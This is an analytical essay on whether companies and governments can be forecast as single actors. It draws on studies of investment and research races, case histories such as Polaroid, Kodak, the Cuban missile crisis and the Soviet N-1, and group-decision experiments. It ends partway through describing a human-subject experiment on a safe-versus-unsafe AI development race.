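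The correlation alone doesn't show that companies react to each other. Two furniture makers may both build factories because both expect people to buy more furniture. To separate these explanations, Bustamante and Frésard looked for changes in one company's investment that had no direct connection with the other's business. In their example, one furniture maker is in Austin and the other is in Boston. Boston companies that make unrelated goods, such as footwear or optical equipment, tend to invest at the same time as the Boston furniture maker, perhaps because local businesses share information. The Austin company doesn't have that information, so if it invests more when those Boston companies do, it has probably seen what its Boston rival is doing.

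By this method, a company raises its investment by about 10% of its usual level when its peers' average investment rises by one standard deviation. As a check, Bustamante and Frésard replaced each peer with a random company from the same place but an unrelated industry. They did this 1,000 times and found no response. The method still depends on companies not hearing the distant local news in some other way.

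A 10% response is substantial, but it isn't necessarily a sign of racing. In Bustamante and Frésard's model, a rival's new factory gives a company a reason to invest less, because it will add to supply and push prices down, and a reason to invest more, because it suggests that the rival expects strong demand. The positive response they measured suggests that learning about demand usually has the stronger effect. The response was larger for smaller companies and those with less precise information of their own, as one would expect if they were learning from others. It was also larger in concentrated industries.

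An AI company that orders more chips after a rival does may likewise have concluded that the market is bigger than it thought. A forecaster who treats this as a race would expect the company to keep buying chips when demand weakens, as long as the rival is ahead, whereas a company that was only learning about demand should cut its orders. Companies can also study their rivals to avoid competing directly with them. *Information flows among rivals and corporate investment* (Bernard, Blackburne and Thornock, 2020) tracked which companies obtained their rivals' public disclosures. Those data predicted how and how much the companies invested relative to those rivals, but the companies seem to have used the information partly to differentiate their products.

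### Ten drug companies

The most direct test of racing comes from the pharmaceutical industry, which economists had often described as a prime example of it. *Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) uses internal records from ten major drug companies, covering more than 17 years, that show spending and results for each research programme. The records cover drug discovery, the search for promising new drugs, but not later clinical development.

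Cockburn and Henderson had records for each research programme, so they could compare heart research with heart research and observe the same companies competing in many different markets. Published company accounts would have been much less useful. A company might respond to a rival's increased research on heart drugs by moving money from cancer research to its own heart programme. Its total research budget would stay the same, and anyone who saw only the total would conclude that it hadn't reacted.

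The study tested a prediction from winner-take-all models. If only the first company to find a drug profits from it, rivals push each other into spending more than either would like. In such a race, a company should spend more on a programme when its rivals do. A rival's discovery should also make the company's own research less productive, because there is one fewer prize left to find, an effect economists call depletion.

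Cockburn and Henderson found that research spending was only weakly correlated across companies, and that the correlation disappeared once they allowed for technological opportunity, or how promising a field of research was at the time. Companies had apparently moved together because they were responding to the same scientific and market developments. Earlier studies had found that changes in investment were correlated across firms. At the level of research programmes, Cockburn and Henderson found no correlation in either year-to-year changes in spending or unexpected changes, which they called "news".

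Contrary to the depletion prediction, a company's own research tended to be more productive when its rivals' research went well. Cockburn and Henderson concluded that knowledge spills over from one company to another. A rival's success may show that a line of research works, or reveal a method that others can use.

Companies differed significantly in how much they spent, and their spending changed slowly, so rivals' behaviour can explain little of the variation in the short run. If, for example, the correlation between this year's spending and last year's were 0.95, last year's figure would account for 90% of the variation. Even perfect knowledge of rivals' plans could then explain at most the remaining 10%. Cockburn and Henderson suggest that changing a research programme is costly and that companies differ in ways the data don't capture.

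They conclude only that the more extreme models of wasteful racing probably describe the drug industry badly. They had no adequate measure of what the research was worth to society, so they couldn't say whether the industry did too much of it. They also don't claim that the companies ignored each other. Game theory allows many patterns of spending among companies that are all thinking about their rivals, so a weak correlation can't rule out strategic behaviour.

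An average can hide reactions. Suppose five of the ten companies add 50 cents to a programme for every extra dollar a rival spends, while the other five cut 50 cents. The average reaction is zero, although every company is reacting. A forecast of no change would be right about total spending but wrong about each company. Secrecy may also limit reactions, since the figures came from the companies' own files and a company can't match a rival's spending without knowing about it. AI developers may react more strongly to each other's public releases than to each other's research budgets.

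### What a company's identity consists of

Knowing that the company matters doesn't help much in predicting what a company with no track record will do. Henderson and Cockburn's *Scale, Scope and Spillovers* examined why research productivity differs among drug companies. A significant part of the difference came from their mix of research programmes, which changed slowly. Outsiders can often find out what a company is working on, so they can observe some of what looks like corporate character. Another part came from aspects of innovative ability that are harder to measure.

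Differences between companies may also shrink. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2000), in *Untangling the Origins of Competitive Advantage*, followed drug companies as they adopted science-driven drug discovery, a method linked to better performance. The companies differed greatly at the start and for many years afterwards, but those furthest behind caught up fastest. Some of this catching up could be a measurement artefact, because a company that scores unusually low on an imperfect measure one year will tend to score closer to average later. If most of it is real, a company's identity is a better guide to its conduct next year than in ten years, and the category "corporation" becomes more useful for predictions further ahead.

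Cockburn and colleagues also examined whether five company characteristics, including having a scientist as chief executive, went with faster adoption. They singled out only two as significantly related to it, the company's market share and its product mix, and both had modest effects. This is limited evidence from one decision in one industry, but it does not support the idea that a forecaster should start with the chief executive.

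### Trailing the leader in disk drives

Makers of computer disk drives behaved more like racers. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, chose the industry because it was unusually suitable for detecting a race. Lerner found that a company's position helped explain its decision to innovate, and that companies behind the leader innovated more than the leader did. The analysis also accounted for technological opportunity, companies' difficulty in raising money, and firms entering and leaving the industry.

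A leader may move slowly because its new product would take sales from its old one. Suppose a leader earns 100 from its current drive and would earn 120 from a better one that costs 50 to develop. The better drive adds only 20, less than it costs, so the leader waits. A newcomer with no existing sales would gain the whole 120, so it goes ahead. But if the leader expects the newcomer to cut its current earnings to 30, developing the better drive first would add 90, more than the cost, and the leader should try to do so.

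Igami, an economist at Yale, estimated the strength of these motives with data on disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Established companies had strong reasons to pre-empt newcomers and could innovate at substantially lower cost. They were still slower to innovate than newcomers, and reluctance to compete with their own products explained at least 51% of the gap. The estimate depends on Igami's model of how the companies made decisions. If the model is roughly right, a forecaster can predict much of the difference between companies from what each already sells, without knowing about its managers or culture.

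A forecast that the companies behind will innovate more can be right even if they don't overtake the leader. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* tests a model of racing on the same industry from 1977 to 1997. Small companies brought their own innovations to market when a generation of drives was new, but licensed them to others once it was mature. Leaders of mature generations tended to stay in front.

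Races of some kind seem to be common outside these two industries. Thompson and Kuhn (2017) developed a way to identify when companies raced to patent the same idea, and found many such races, especially in information technology. The winners did more follow-on innovation. But two companies can pursue the same patent without either speeding up because of the other, just as the furniture makers might both build factories without reacting to each other. The frequency of patent races is therefore weaker evidence that companies react to rivals than Lerner's result is.

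Lerner's result is compatible with Cockburn and Henderson's because they measured different things. Cockburn and Henderson asked whether research spending rises when rivals' spending does, while Lerner asked whether a company that is behind is more likely to innovate. A drug company that is behind might also hurry, even if its total spending on a programme does not follow its rivals'. The industries may also differ. Lerner found weaker effects where there were many entrants and among companies that made drives for their own use, where rivals probably matter less. Frontier AI has few competitors, who sell to many of the same customers, so it resembles the part of the disk-drive industry where position mattered most. It may also resemble drug discovery, since developers learn from each other's successes.

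Lerner couldn't control which companies fell behind, and they may differ from leaders in other ways. A statistically significant effect may also improve forecasts only slightly. Suppose five companies have an average chance of 20% of releasing a major improvement in a given quarter, but the leader's chance is 8% and each of the others' is 23%. Forecasting 20% for all five gives an expected Brier score of 0.160, and using the correct figures improves it only to 0.156. But a customer deciding whether to wait for the leader's next product would much prefer to know that the chance is 8%.

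### Choosing what to look up

Past spending is the best starting point for predicting a company's research budget next year, as it was for defence budgets, followed by the company's mix of projects. The drug-company data suggest that a rival's spending would add little. News about the technology and the market is more useful than studies of individual managers for predicting whether spending across an industry will rise or fall, because companies respond to much of the same news. "Corporations" is a reasonably useful unit for that prediction, even though the companies spend very different amounts.

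A company's position in the race is most useful for predicting who will bring out the next improvement, at least when a few companies sell competing products and can see how far ahead the leader is. A forecaster needs only a ranking of the companies and a list of what each one sells, which are usually public. The ranking can change within months, though, so a prediction that a company will hurry because it is behind has to be revised once it takes the lead. If it keeps hurrying after that, its behaviour is evidence about the company itself, not just its position.

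## Case histories: companies and states facing a new technology

To distinguish a company's own traits from the effects of its position in a race, researchers have to use interviews and archives to trace how it made decisions. These case histories supply much of the evidence against predicting behaviour from broad categories such as "corporation" and "government", and against assuming that each company or state acts as a single agent. They also show how much a forecaster would have needed to know, and how early, to predict what happened.

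### Film makers and the digital camera

In the 1990s, digital cameras threatened all the big makers of photographic film. A forecaster who reasoned from broad categories might have predicted that "incumbents", meaning companies already established in a market, would fail to adapt.

Polaroid went bankrupt in 2001, though it hadn't been slow to develop digital technology. It had led the market for instant photography, and its sales grew by 23% a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s, according to Davies's MIT lecture slides, *Technology & Strategy*. It began working on electronic imaging in the early 1980s, spent 42% of its research budget on digital imaging in 1989, and had a working prototype of a high-resolution digital camera by 1992. It didn't sell one until 1996, when about forty other companies were already in the market.

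*Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) traces Polaroid's delay in selling a digital camera to the beliefs of its senior managers. The company had always made its money from film, as razor makers do from blades. Davies quotes from the study the view that in photography "all the money is in the software", meaning the film. The managers also believed that long-term research led to great products and that great products created their own markets. So they willingly funded digital research but resisted selling a camera that used no film, although newer staff tried to persuade them.

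Some invented figures show how the belief could mislead them. Suppose Polaroid makes nothing on an instant camera, but its owner then buys film that earns the company $50 a year for five years. A digital camera earns $60 once. By the managers' usual test, each digital camera sold instead of an instant one costs the company $190. That is correct as long as the customer would otherwise have bought film. Once forty other companies sell digital cameras, a customer who wants one will buy it elsewhere if Polaroid doesn't offer it, so Polaroid will earn either $60 from that customer or nothing.

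Reluctance to compete with its own products, which slowed the leading disk-drive makers, could explain Polaroid's caution in 1992. It explains the caution less well in 1996, when rivals could take the customers whatever Polaroid did, so the managers' beliefs probably mattered too. A forecaster could have seen those beliefs in how Polaroid priced its cameras and film, without reading any minutes. Treating Polaroid as a unitary actor would have caused little trouble, since the people at the top agreed with each other and got their way, but a forecaster could have gone wrong by assuming that they saw the market as an outsider did.

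Kodak went bankrupt in 2012, although it had adapted to digital photography. Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, studied half a century of the company's decisions using organisational charts, technical reports and other internal documents. She found little evidence of inertia, although many people think Kodak failed because it ignored digital cameras. Kodak spent heavily on research, bought companies with promising imaging technology and sold several digital products. It had separate business units for digital technology from the 1980s, and in 2005 it sold more digital cameras in the United States than any other company. But it did not find a replacement for its profits on film, because many electronics companies could make digital cameras and phones later took much of the market.

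Fujifilm faced the same fall in demand for film and survived. It also sold digital cameras, but relied more on other businesses that used its knowledge of chemistry and thin coatings, such as making films for liquid-crystal screens, and it expanded in medical equipment and drugs. Kodak had once owned similar businesses. It bought the drug company Sterling in 1988 and sold it in 1994, the same year it finished separating from its chemicals division, and it sold its medical imaging business in 2007. The two companies therefore differed more in which other businesses they kept than in how they responded to the digital camera. They also had different chief executives and shareholders, and comparing only two companies can't show which difference mattered most.

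Whether "incumbents will fail to adapt" was a good forecast depends on what counts as failing.

| Film maker | What happened to its consumer film business | What happened to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Polaroid | Collapsed | Went bankrupt in 2001 |
| Kodak | Collapsed | Went bankrupt in 2012 |
| Fujifilm | Shrank to a small part of sales | Survived |
| Agfa-Gevaert | Sold in 2004 to a new firm that failed within a year | Survived |
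| Konica Minolta | Closed after a decision in 2006 | Survived |

Someone who predicted with certainty that the film business would shrink drastically at all five companies would have been right every time. Someone who was certain that all five would go bankrupt would have had a Brier score of 0.60, much worse than the 0.25 from giving each a 50% chance. A class forecaster who somehow knew that two of the five would fail, and gave each a 40% chance, would still have scored 0.24. To beat that, an expert who said with certainty which companies would go bankrupt needed to be right about at least four of the five.

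The class forecast also gives the wrong reason for some failures. An investor who thought incumbents failed because they neglected new technology would have been reassured by Polaroid's and Kodak's research budgets. Cohen and Tripsas (2018), who followed photography firms through the change to digital technology, remarked that surprisingly little empirical work had examined why some incumbents are better than others at inventing in a new field.

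### Three explanations of one blockade

Governments leave more records of their disputes than companies do. The best-known attempt to explain a government's decision from the inside is Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), which covers the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles. Allison explained these events three times, each with a different model.

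His first model is the unitary-actor assumption that a government has aims, compares its options and chooses the best one. The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States and could make up some of the difference cheaply by putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba. The United States chose a blockade because it was firm without starting a war and left the next move to Moscow.

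The second model treats a government as a collection of organisations that follow routines. It explains why the Soviets did not camouflage the missile sites until American planes had found them. This puzzled Allison under the first model, because a government that wanted to surprise its enemy would have hidden the sites. The units that built them were following their usual procedures, which nobody had adapted to Cuba. Soviet troops who were meant to be there secretly even decorated their barracks with Red Army stars visible from the air.

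In the third model, a decision results from bargaining between officials with different interests and unequal influence. Most of Kennedy's advisers first favoured an air strike, but his brother Robert, the attorney general, and his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, who were closer to him, preferred a blockade. Kennedy also had to look strong, because Republicans in Congress were making Cuba an issue in the coming elections.

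| Model | Why the United States chose a blockade | What a forecaster would have needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| One rational actor | It put pressure on Moscow with less risk of war than an air strike | American aims and the likely results of each option |
| Organisational routines | The navy had a plan ready, while the air force's plan called for much heavier bombing than Kennedy wanted | The plans that each service had prepared |
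| Bargaining between officials | The advisers closest to Kennedy wanted it | Who was in the room, what they wanted and how much each of them counted |

The second model probably adds most for a forecaster, because plans exist before a crisis begins. Someone who knew that the air force had no small bombing plan available and could not promise to destroy every missile had good reason to think Kennedy would reject an air strike. The third model needs information that outsiders rarely have until years later. Allison admitted that he knew too little about Soviet politics to apply it properly to Moscow. He guessed correctly that Kennedy had made a secret deal to remove American missiles from Turkey, but Soviet records later showed that the advisers he thought were with Khrushchev during the crisis weren't there.

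Stephen Krasner attacked the whole approach in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972). The president appoints the senior officials who bargain with him, decides which of them to consult and can overrule them. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, joined the discussions because the president trusted him, although his office had nothing to do with missiles. Krasner thought that routines and departmental interests mattered mainly where the president wasn't paying attention, so an analyst should begin with the president's values. He also worried that Allison's account let leaders avoid responsibility for what their governments did, though that is separate from whether the account predicts well.

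Krasner's argument suggests using different units for different parts of the same event. A forecaster should study the leader to predict whether there will be a blockade, and the army's habits to predict whether the missile sites will be camouflaged. The discussions in 1962 also give little support to a popular version of the third model, in which officials' opinions depend on their jobs. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, argued early for a blockade, while Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who held no office at the time, argued for an air strike.

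Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond examined the logic of all three models in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992). They thought Allison had made the first model too weak, because a rational government can be uncertain, have several aims and anticipate its opponent's moves. In the second, they thought he had inferred too quickly that organisations with simple routines behave simply, when many simple rules working together can produce complicated behaviour. They called the third model an "analytical kitchen sink" because it had so many variables that it ruled out almost nothing. They also thought it gave too little weight to the president's position as everyone else's superior.

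An invented example shows the problem with so many variables. Five officials each favour one of three options, and each has low, medium or high influence. That gives nine possibilities for each official and 59,049 for the group. A historian who knows that the government chose a blockade can pick one of the many combinations that lead to a blockade, but a forecaster has to say beforehand which combination is true, and a mistake about one influential official may change the forecast.

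Allison had made much the same complaint about the single-actor model, pointing out that an imaginative analyst can find some aim that makes any government action look rational. Explanations based on a government's aims and explanations based on its officials' influence can therefore both be made to fit any outcome. The only way to answer this objection is to write down the aims, or how much influence each official has, before the decision. When Ostrom did something like this for American defence budgets, neither the single-actor model nor the budget-process model beat a naive forecast.

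### The Soviet Union's two races to the Moon

The Soviet Union tried to land a man on the Moon while its leading engineers were competing with each other. *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014) describes an industry of design bureaus, each controlled by a chief designer who needed a steady supply of government contracts. A Military-Industrial Commission, set up in December 1957, was supposed to coordinate them. Its officials understood missiles but knew little about space travel, and they often approved several proposals for the same job to avoid offending a designer's powerful patrons.

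Sergei Korolev's bureau had built the rocket that launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In June 1960, the Communist Party and the government approved Korolev's plan for a much bigger rocket, the N-1. The armed forces, which paid for most space work, did not want the N-1. At a meeting that September, a general in charge of buying missiles asked what military purpose a 75-ton spaceship would serve. Korolev proposed space battle stations and belts of military satellites, and conceded in a letter that some of his ideas might seem "somewhat fantastic".

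The N-1 needed powerful engines, and Valentin Glushko was the country's leading engine designer. He and Korolev had been forced to denounce each other during Stalin's purges, and had later worked together in a prison camp for engineers. By 1961 they disagreed about fuel. Korolev wanted kerosene and liquid oxygen, which lift more weight but have to be loaded shortly before launch because the oxygen must be kept extremely cold. Glushko wanted chemicals that were poisonous and lifted less, but could be stored in a rocket for a long time. The armed forces preferred those because they wanted missiles they could fire at once, so Glushko could develop one engine and sell it for both missiles and space rockets.

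In July 1962, a special commission set up by Khrushchev and led by Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, settled the matter. After two weeks of argument, it voted unanimously for Korolev's choice. Glushko then refused to build the engines. Khrushchev tried to reconcile the two men by inviting them and their wives to his country house, but failed. The job went to Nikolai Kuznetsov, a designer of aircraft engines whose organisation had never flown a rocket engine.

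The Soviet Union did not decide to race the Americans to the Moon until 3 August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy had announced the American goal. Siddiqi (2004) published the details of the decree in *A secret uncovered*. The decree gave the landing to Korolev's bureau, with a target date of 1967–68, but gave a crewed flight around the Moon to a rival bureau under Vladimir Chelomei, which would use a different rocket and spacecraft.

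Khrushchev had favoured Chelomei, who employed Khrushchev's son. After Khrushchev lost power in October 1964, the new leadership reviewed Chelomei's projects and cancelled several. A history published by NASA describes a letter in which Korolev asked for a single lunar programme with priority for the N-1, partly to protect his monopoly. In mid-August 1965, the government could still have chosen an integrated or a fragmented programme. Korolev won control of the flight around the Moon that October, but the competition continued. Glushko and Chelomei got government money for another giant rocket while more than 500 organisations were working on the N-1. The government dropped the second rocket only in 1968.

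Kuznetsov had trouble testing his engines because most of the test facilities at the main site were busy with Glushko's missile engines. Nobody built a stand that could test the N-1's whole first stage on the ground. The rocket flew four times between 1969 and 1972 and failed every time. By the start of 1973 the programme had cost about $7.2 billion by Siddiqi's rough conversion, compared with a planned $4 billion for the whole lunar effort. The government cancelled it in 1974.

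A forecaster who predicted in 1961 that the Soviet Union would race the United States to the Moon would have been right, but would have expected the Soviet response much sooner. Soviet designers and officials did not take the American programme seriously until about 1963. Treating the state as a single actor can explain some of the delay, since the Soviet Union was behind in long-range missiles and had good reason to fund those first, but it doesn't explain why a state short of money paid for two lunar programmes.

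Knowing who controlled the budget would have helped more in predicting the course of the Soviet Moon programme than knowing about the feud. Rodion Malinovskii, the minister of defence, told air force officials in January 1965 that the country could not afford flights to the Moon and would not make them. His successor refused to provide money or people. Anyone who knew that the armed forces controlled most of the resources and would get little from a Moon rocket could have predicted that the programme would be short of money and people.

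It's hard to say how much damage the quarrel did. The late start, the shortage of money and the missing test facilities might have been enough to lose the race even if Glushko had cooperated. He also had technical reasons for refusing, since his last attempt at a large oxygen engine with a single combustion chamber had repeatedly exploded in tests. But the armed forces trusted Glushko and gave his bureau test sites, so the quarrel probably made the shortage of facilities worse.

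The case also fits poorly with models in which one state reacts to another. The two designers cited the United States to support opposite choices. Glushko told the commission's members and other officials that American missiles were moving to storable fuels. Korolev counted 21 large American engines, of which 19 used liquid oxygen. Soviet officials found it hard to tell real American programmes from journalists' speculation, so each designer could present his project as the answer to an American threat. An outsider who knew that Moscow wanted to match Washington would have correctly predicted a big rocket, but could not have predicted its fuel from that alone.

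The evidence for Krasner's view that the leader decides is mixed. Khrushchev either couldn't make Glushko cooperate or chose not to accept the consequences of forcing him while Soviet missiles depended on Glushko's engines. But when Khrushchev lost power, the designer he favoured lost influence too. The idea that opinions depend on jobs fits Glushko's career better than it fit the American advisers' careers. In 1974 he took over Korolev's old organisation and immediately proposed a new family of giant rockets that burned kerosene and liquid oxygen.

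The Soviet state had behaved more like a single actor in the race for the atomic bomb. Siddiqi notes that the bomb project had almost limitless resources and, until the late 1950s, no competing design organisations. He regards it as an exception that historians have wrongly taken as typical. The armed forces and the leadership both wanted a bomb, whereas Korolev had to persuade his main client to want the N-1. A forecaster deciding whether to treat a government as one actor could therefore ask whether the people who control the money want the technology themselves.

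### The missile race between two players

*Military Technology Races* (Koubi, 1999), a study of weapons research, supports the use of whole countries as units. According to figures it cites, the two superpowers accounted for about half of the world's military spending in the early 1980s but about 80% of its military research. It also reports that American spending on military research doubled between 1981 and 1987, while the defence budget as a whole grew by 38%.

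In her model, two nations, each treated as a single decision-maker, must complete several stages of research to obtain a new weapon. Each nation's effort depends on its position relative to its rival, and the nation that is behind works harder. She compared this pattern with the history of the American and Soviet missile programmes and reported a close match.

In broad outline, the missile race looks like the country that was behind repeatedly hurrying to catch up. After the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans believed they were behind, and the United States sped up its own missile programmes. By 1961 it was well ahead. The Soviet Union then built missiles quickly throughout the 1960s, while the United States stopped at 1,054 long-range land-based missiles in 1967. The Soviet total passed the American one a few years later. This outline can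 be explained without knowing anything about the Soviet rocket designers Korolev and Glushko or the American air force.

The match is less impressive than it might seem, because another model that also treats nations as single actors gives a different answer about which nation should spend more when one is ahead. In Koubi's (1998) *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, the leader outspends the laggard. Nations devote most to developing the weapon when they are level, and both work harder when the follower catches up.

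Either result can make sense, depending on what being first is worth. Suppose a weapon is worth 100 to the first nation that completes it and nothing to the other. The leader has one stage left and the follower has two, and a nation that makes an effort has a 50% chance of completing a stage each year. If both try, the leader finishes first 78% of the time and the follower 11%, with a tie the rest of the time. The follower has much less to gain from its effort, so it may give up. Now suppose that there is no final prize, but being behind leaves a nation open to attack, while a longer lead adds little to its safety. Then the follower has more reason to hurry. (These examples are much simpler than Koubi's models and only show why the direction can change.)

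A forecaster who treats nations as single actors still has to know what kind of race they are in. If the historian chooses the model after seeing which nation spent more, the unitary account becomes as flexible as Allison's third model. It is also often unclear whether the United States or the Soviet Union was making the greater effort, because Soviet accounts are hard to convert into dollars. Missile numbers are better known, but they measure production as well as research.

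The Soviet side of the missile race was no more united than the lunar programme. In the late 1960s, Chelomei and another chief designer, Mikhail Yangel, fought over the contract for the next generation of long-range missiles in what people later called the "little civil war". Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev, couldn't decide between them and paid for both. The episode contradicts the unitary-actor assumption, but not necessarily Koubi's prediction about total effort. Paying for two missiles increased Soviet spending, as one would expect of a nation trying hard to catch up, even though the increase resulted from Brezhnev's failure to choose.

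Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, was more sceptical about how closely the superpowers reacted to each other. He thought Soviet defence planning followed five-year cycles and had too much bureaucratic inertia to answer each American move. In his view, Soviet planners responded to the overall level of American defence spending and to the technical details of particular weapons they might have to face, but a new American programme did not usually lead them to start a major one of their own. Gray had a stake in this argument, since opponents of new American missiles were warning that each one would provoke a Soviet response.

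If Gray is right, the forecast that "the Soviet Union will respond" is more reliable for its budget than for a particular weapon. He also objected to assuming that the United States and the Soviet Union would respond in the same way. American negotiators in the 1970s assumed that both sides wanted to reduce the burden of defence and agree on a ceiling for weapons, but Gray thought only the United States did. Waltz expected competition to make states behave alike, whereas Gray thought each state raced in a way that suited its own political system. On Gray's view, a forecaster can use a country as the unit but should be careful about treating "governments" as a class.

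### Known endings

Historians usually choose a case because something memorable happened, and they know the result before they begin. Kodak and the N-1 attract attention because they failed. Suppose half of all big state projects have a bitter quarrel between leading engineers, and the quarrels make no difference to success. A historian who studies ten failures will find a quarrel in about five of them, and each will look like a cause. To learn whether quarrels matter, the historian also has to count them in successful projects.

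The American lunar programme also had a dispute over design. Wernher von Braun's centre in Alabama had planned to assemble the mission in orbit around the Earth, while other engineers wanted to send a small landing craft down from orbit around the Moon. Von Braun accepted the second plan in June 1962, and NASA announced it in July, the same month that Keldysh's commission met. Kennedy's science adviser kept objecting for months. If Apollo had failed, historians could have blamed this dispute. The more useful difference between the two countries may be that von Braun built the rocket after conceding, while Glushko walked out, but nobody could have been sure in advance that either man would do so.

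Comparing a failure with a success helps, but a single pair leaves too many explanations open. If a researcher checks 20 unrelated yes-or-no facts about two companies, and each fact is as likely to be true as false, the companies will differ on about ten of them by chance. The researcher could cite any of the ten to explain why Fujifilm survived and Kodak didn't. People also apply lessons from such cases to very different industries. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, Gavetti recalls that a meeting of health-care chief executives reminded him of Polaroid and Kodak in the 1990s. He may be right about the resemblance, but he can't learn from the Polaroid study how often executives in that position fail.

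Some of the most persuasive detail also becomes public too late to use in forecasting. Soviet censors repeatedly blocked a journalist's account of the lunar programme, which appeared only in August 1989. In 1974, the year the programme ended, the American newscaster Walter Cronkite told viewers that the Russians had never been in the race. A Washington analyst who wanted to forecast the N-1's chances in 1965 from the relationship between its two leading designers would have needed to know about their quarrel. Moscow did not admit that the programme they worked on existed.

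## Laboratory experiments on groups and races

In a laboratory, researchers can run the same race hundreds of times and record every choice, even in races where nothing memorable happens. Economists and psychologists have used experiments to study whether groups act more like a single calculating agent than individuals do, and how much people differ when they face the same race.

### Groups as players

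In *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (2012), Charness and Sutter reviewed experiments that compared individuals with small groups and concluded that groups are more likely to make the choices that standard game theory predicts. *Are groups more rational than individuals* (Conversable Economist, 2012), a blog post by an editor of the journal that published the review, describes some of the tasks.

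In the "beauty contest" game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to half the average of the other choices wins. A player who expects the others to pick at random, averaging 50, should pick 25. A player who expects them to work that out should pick 12 or 13, and if everyone keeps reasoning like this, they all end up at zero. Groups pick lower numbers than individuals, as if they had thought one step further. A lower number doesn't always win, since zero is a poor choice against people who average 25. But the result suggests that a company's strategists will think further ahead about a rival's plans together than any one of them would alone.

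In another task, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who was deeply concerned about discrimination, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In early research, 85% of individuals got this wrong, while pairs and groups of three made fewer errors. Groups can do better just because they are more likely to include someone who sees the answer. If 15% of people see it and can always convince the others, the error rate falls to 72% for pairs and 61% for groups of three.

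In *Effort and Performance*, groups whose members shared the reward and could interact did as well as their best member would have done alone. People who shared the reward but couldn't communicate tried less hard. A group can match its best member only if the others recognise a good answer, which is harder when directors are arguing about whether to release a product early.

Groups also tend to keep more for themselves, though not in every game. Charness and Sutter, in *Suggested further reading*, list results from further experiments, including these:

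| Task | Groups compared with individuals |
|---|---|
| Propose how to split a sum; if the other side refuses, nobody gets anything | Groups of three demanded about 10 percentage points more |
| Send money to a partner, who receives three times as much and can return some | Groups sent less in one study but not in another, and returned less in both, though only slightly less in one |
| Give any part of a sum to a powerless partner | Pairs gave about the same, but groups of three gave almost 40% less |
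| Trade a fictitious asset | Pairs produced smaller price bubbles |
| Choose between lotteries | Studies disagree about whether groups take more or less risk |

The way a group communicates can change what it does. In one experiment, one player offered a wage and another chose how much costly effort to give in return. Groups that used electronic chat offered lower wages and gave less effort than individuals. Groups that met face to face offered about the same wages as individuals and gave more effort.

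Psychologists have found a similar difference in how groups treat each other. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) pooled 130 comparisons in which players had reasons both to cooperate and to compete, and found that groups were generally more competitive with each other than individuals were. Most such experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which competing pays each side better whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both compete. According to *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, researchers have also observed the difference in Japan, in a negotiation task, and outside the laboratory.

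Wildschut and colleagues found a larger difference in competitiveness between groups and individuals when the conflict of interest was severe, when participants could communicate freely, and when group members made one decision together instead of separate ones. The difference was smaller when the experimenters had the opponent reciprocate. If this carries over to companies, acting as a group should increase their competitiveness most in a winner-take-all race, and less when rivals reciprocate each other's moves.

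Groups might compete harder than individuals do because they are greedier or because they fear each other more. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* describes a design that separates these motives by varying whether each side is one person or a group of three. Greed should increase with the size of a player's own side, and fear with the size of the opponent's. In earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments, cooperation was lowest between two groups, highest between two individuals, and in between when a group played an individual, so both motives seem to matter. A founder who makes every decision alone may therefore still compete harder against a large company than against another founder. Pinter, Insko and colleagues found in *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity* that leaders who were accountable to their group were more competitive than individuals.

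These results partly support the unitary-actor assumption. Small groups often behave more like the calculating player in game theory than individuals do, so a forecaster can sometimes model a group as one agent without knowing what each member thinks. But the group doesn't simply act as its average member would alone, so someone who knows that a company's executives are generous in private life may expect too much cooperation from the company. The members' characters can still affect the decision. In the experiment where pairs gave money to a powerless partner, the more generous member had more influence when the two disagreed.

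The experimenters also gave the members of each group a shared reward, so most of the experiments leave out the conflicts of interest inside companies that concern critics of the unitary-actor assumption. A difference between the average group and the average individual also does not show that groups are more alike than individuals are, as they would have to be for a class term such as "corporation" to be useful.

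### A race with a safe option

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them at random. Each person represented a company in a technology race. The rules were as follows:

1. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe 1.5 steps.
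2. Each round pays 1 unit to both players if both choose Safe and 2 units to both if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the unsafe player gets 2.4 units and the safe one gets 0.6.
3. After the fifth round and every later one, the race has a 20% chance of ending. It lasts nine rounds on average.
4. The player with the most steps wins 100 units, worth £2. Tied players get 50 units each.
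5. A player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The maximum risk was the only rule that differed between the three versions of the experiment. The following table shows the average number of units that a player would earn in a nine-round race:

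| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

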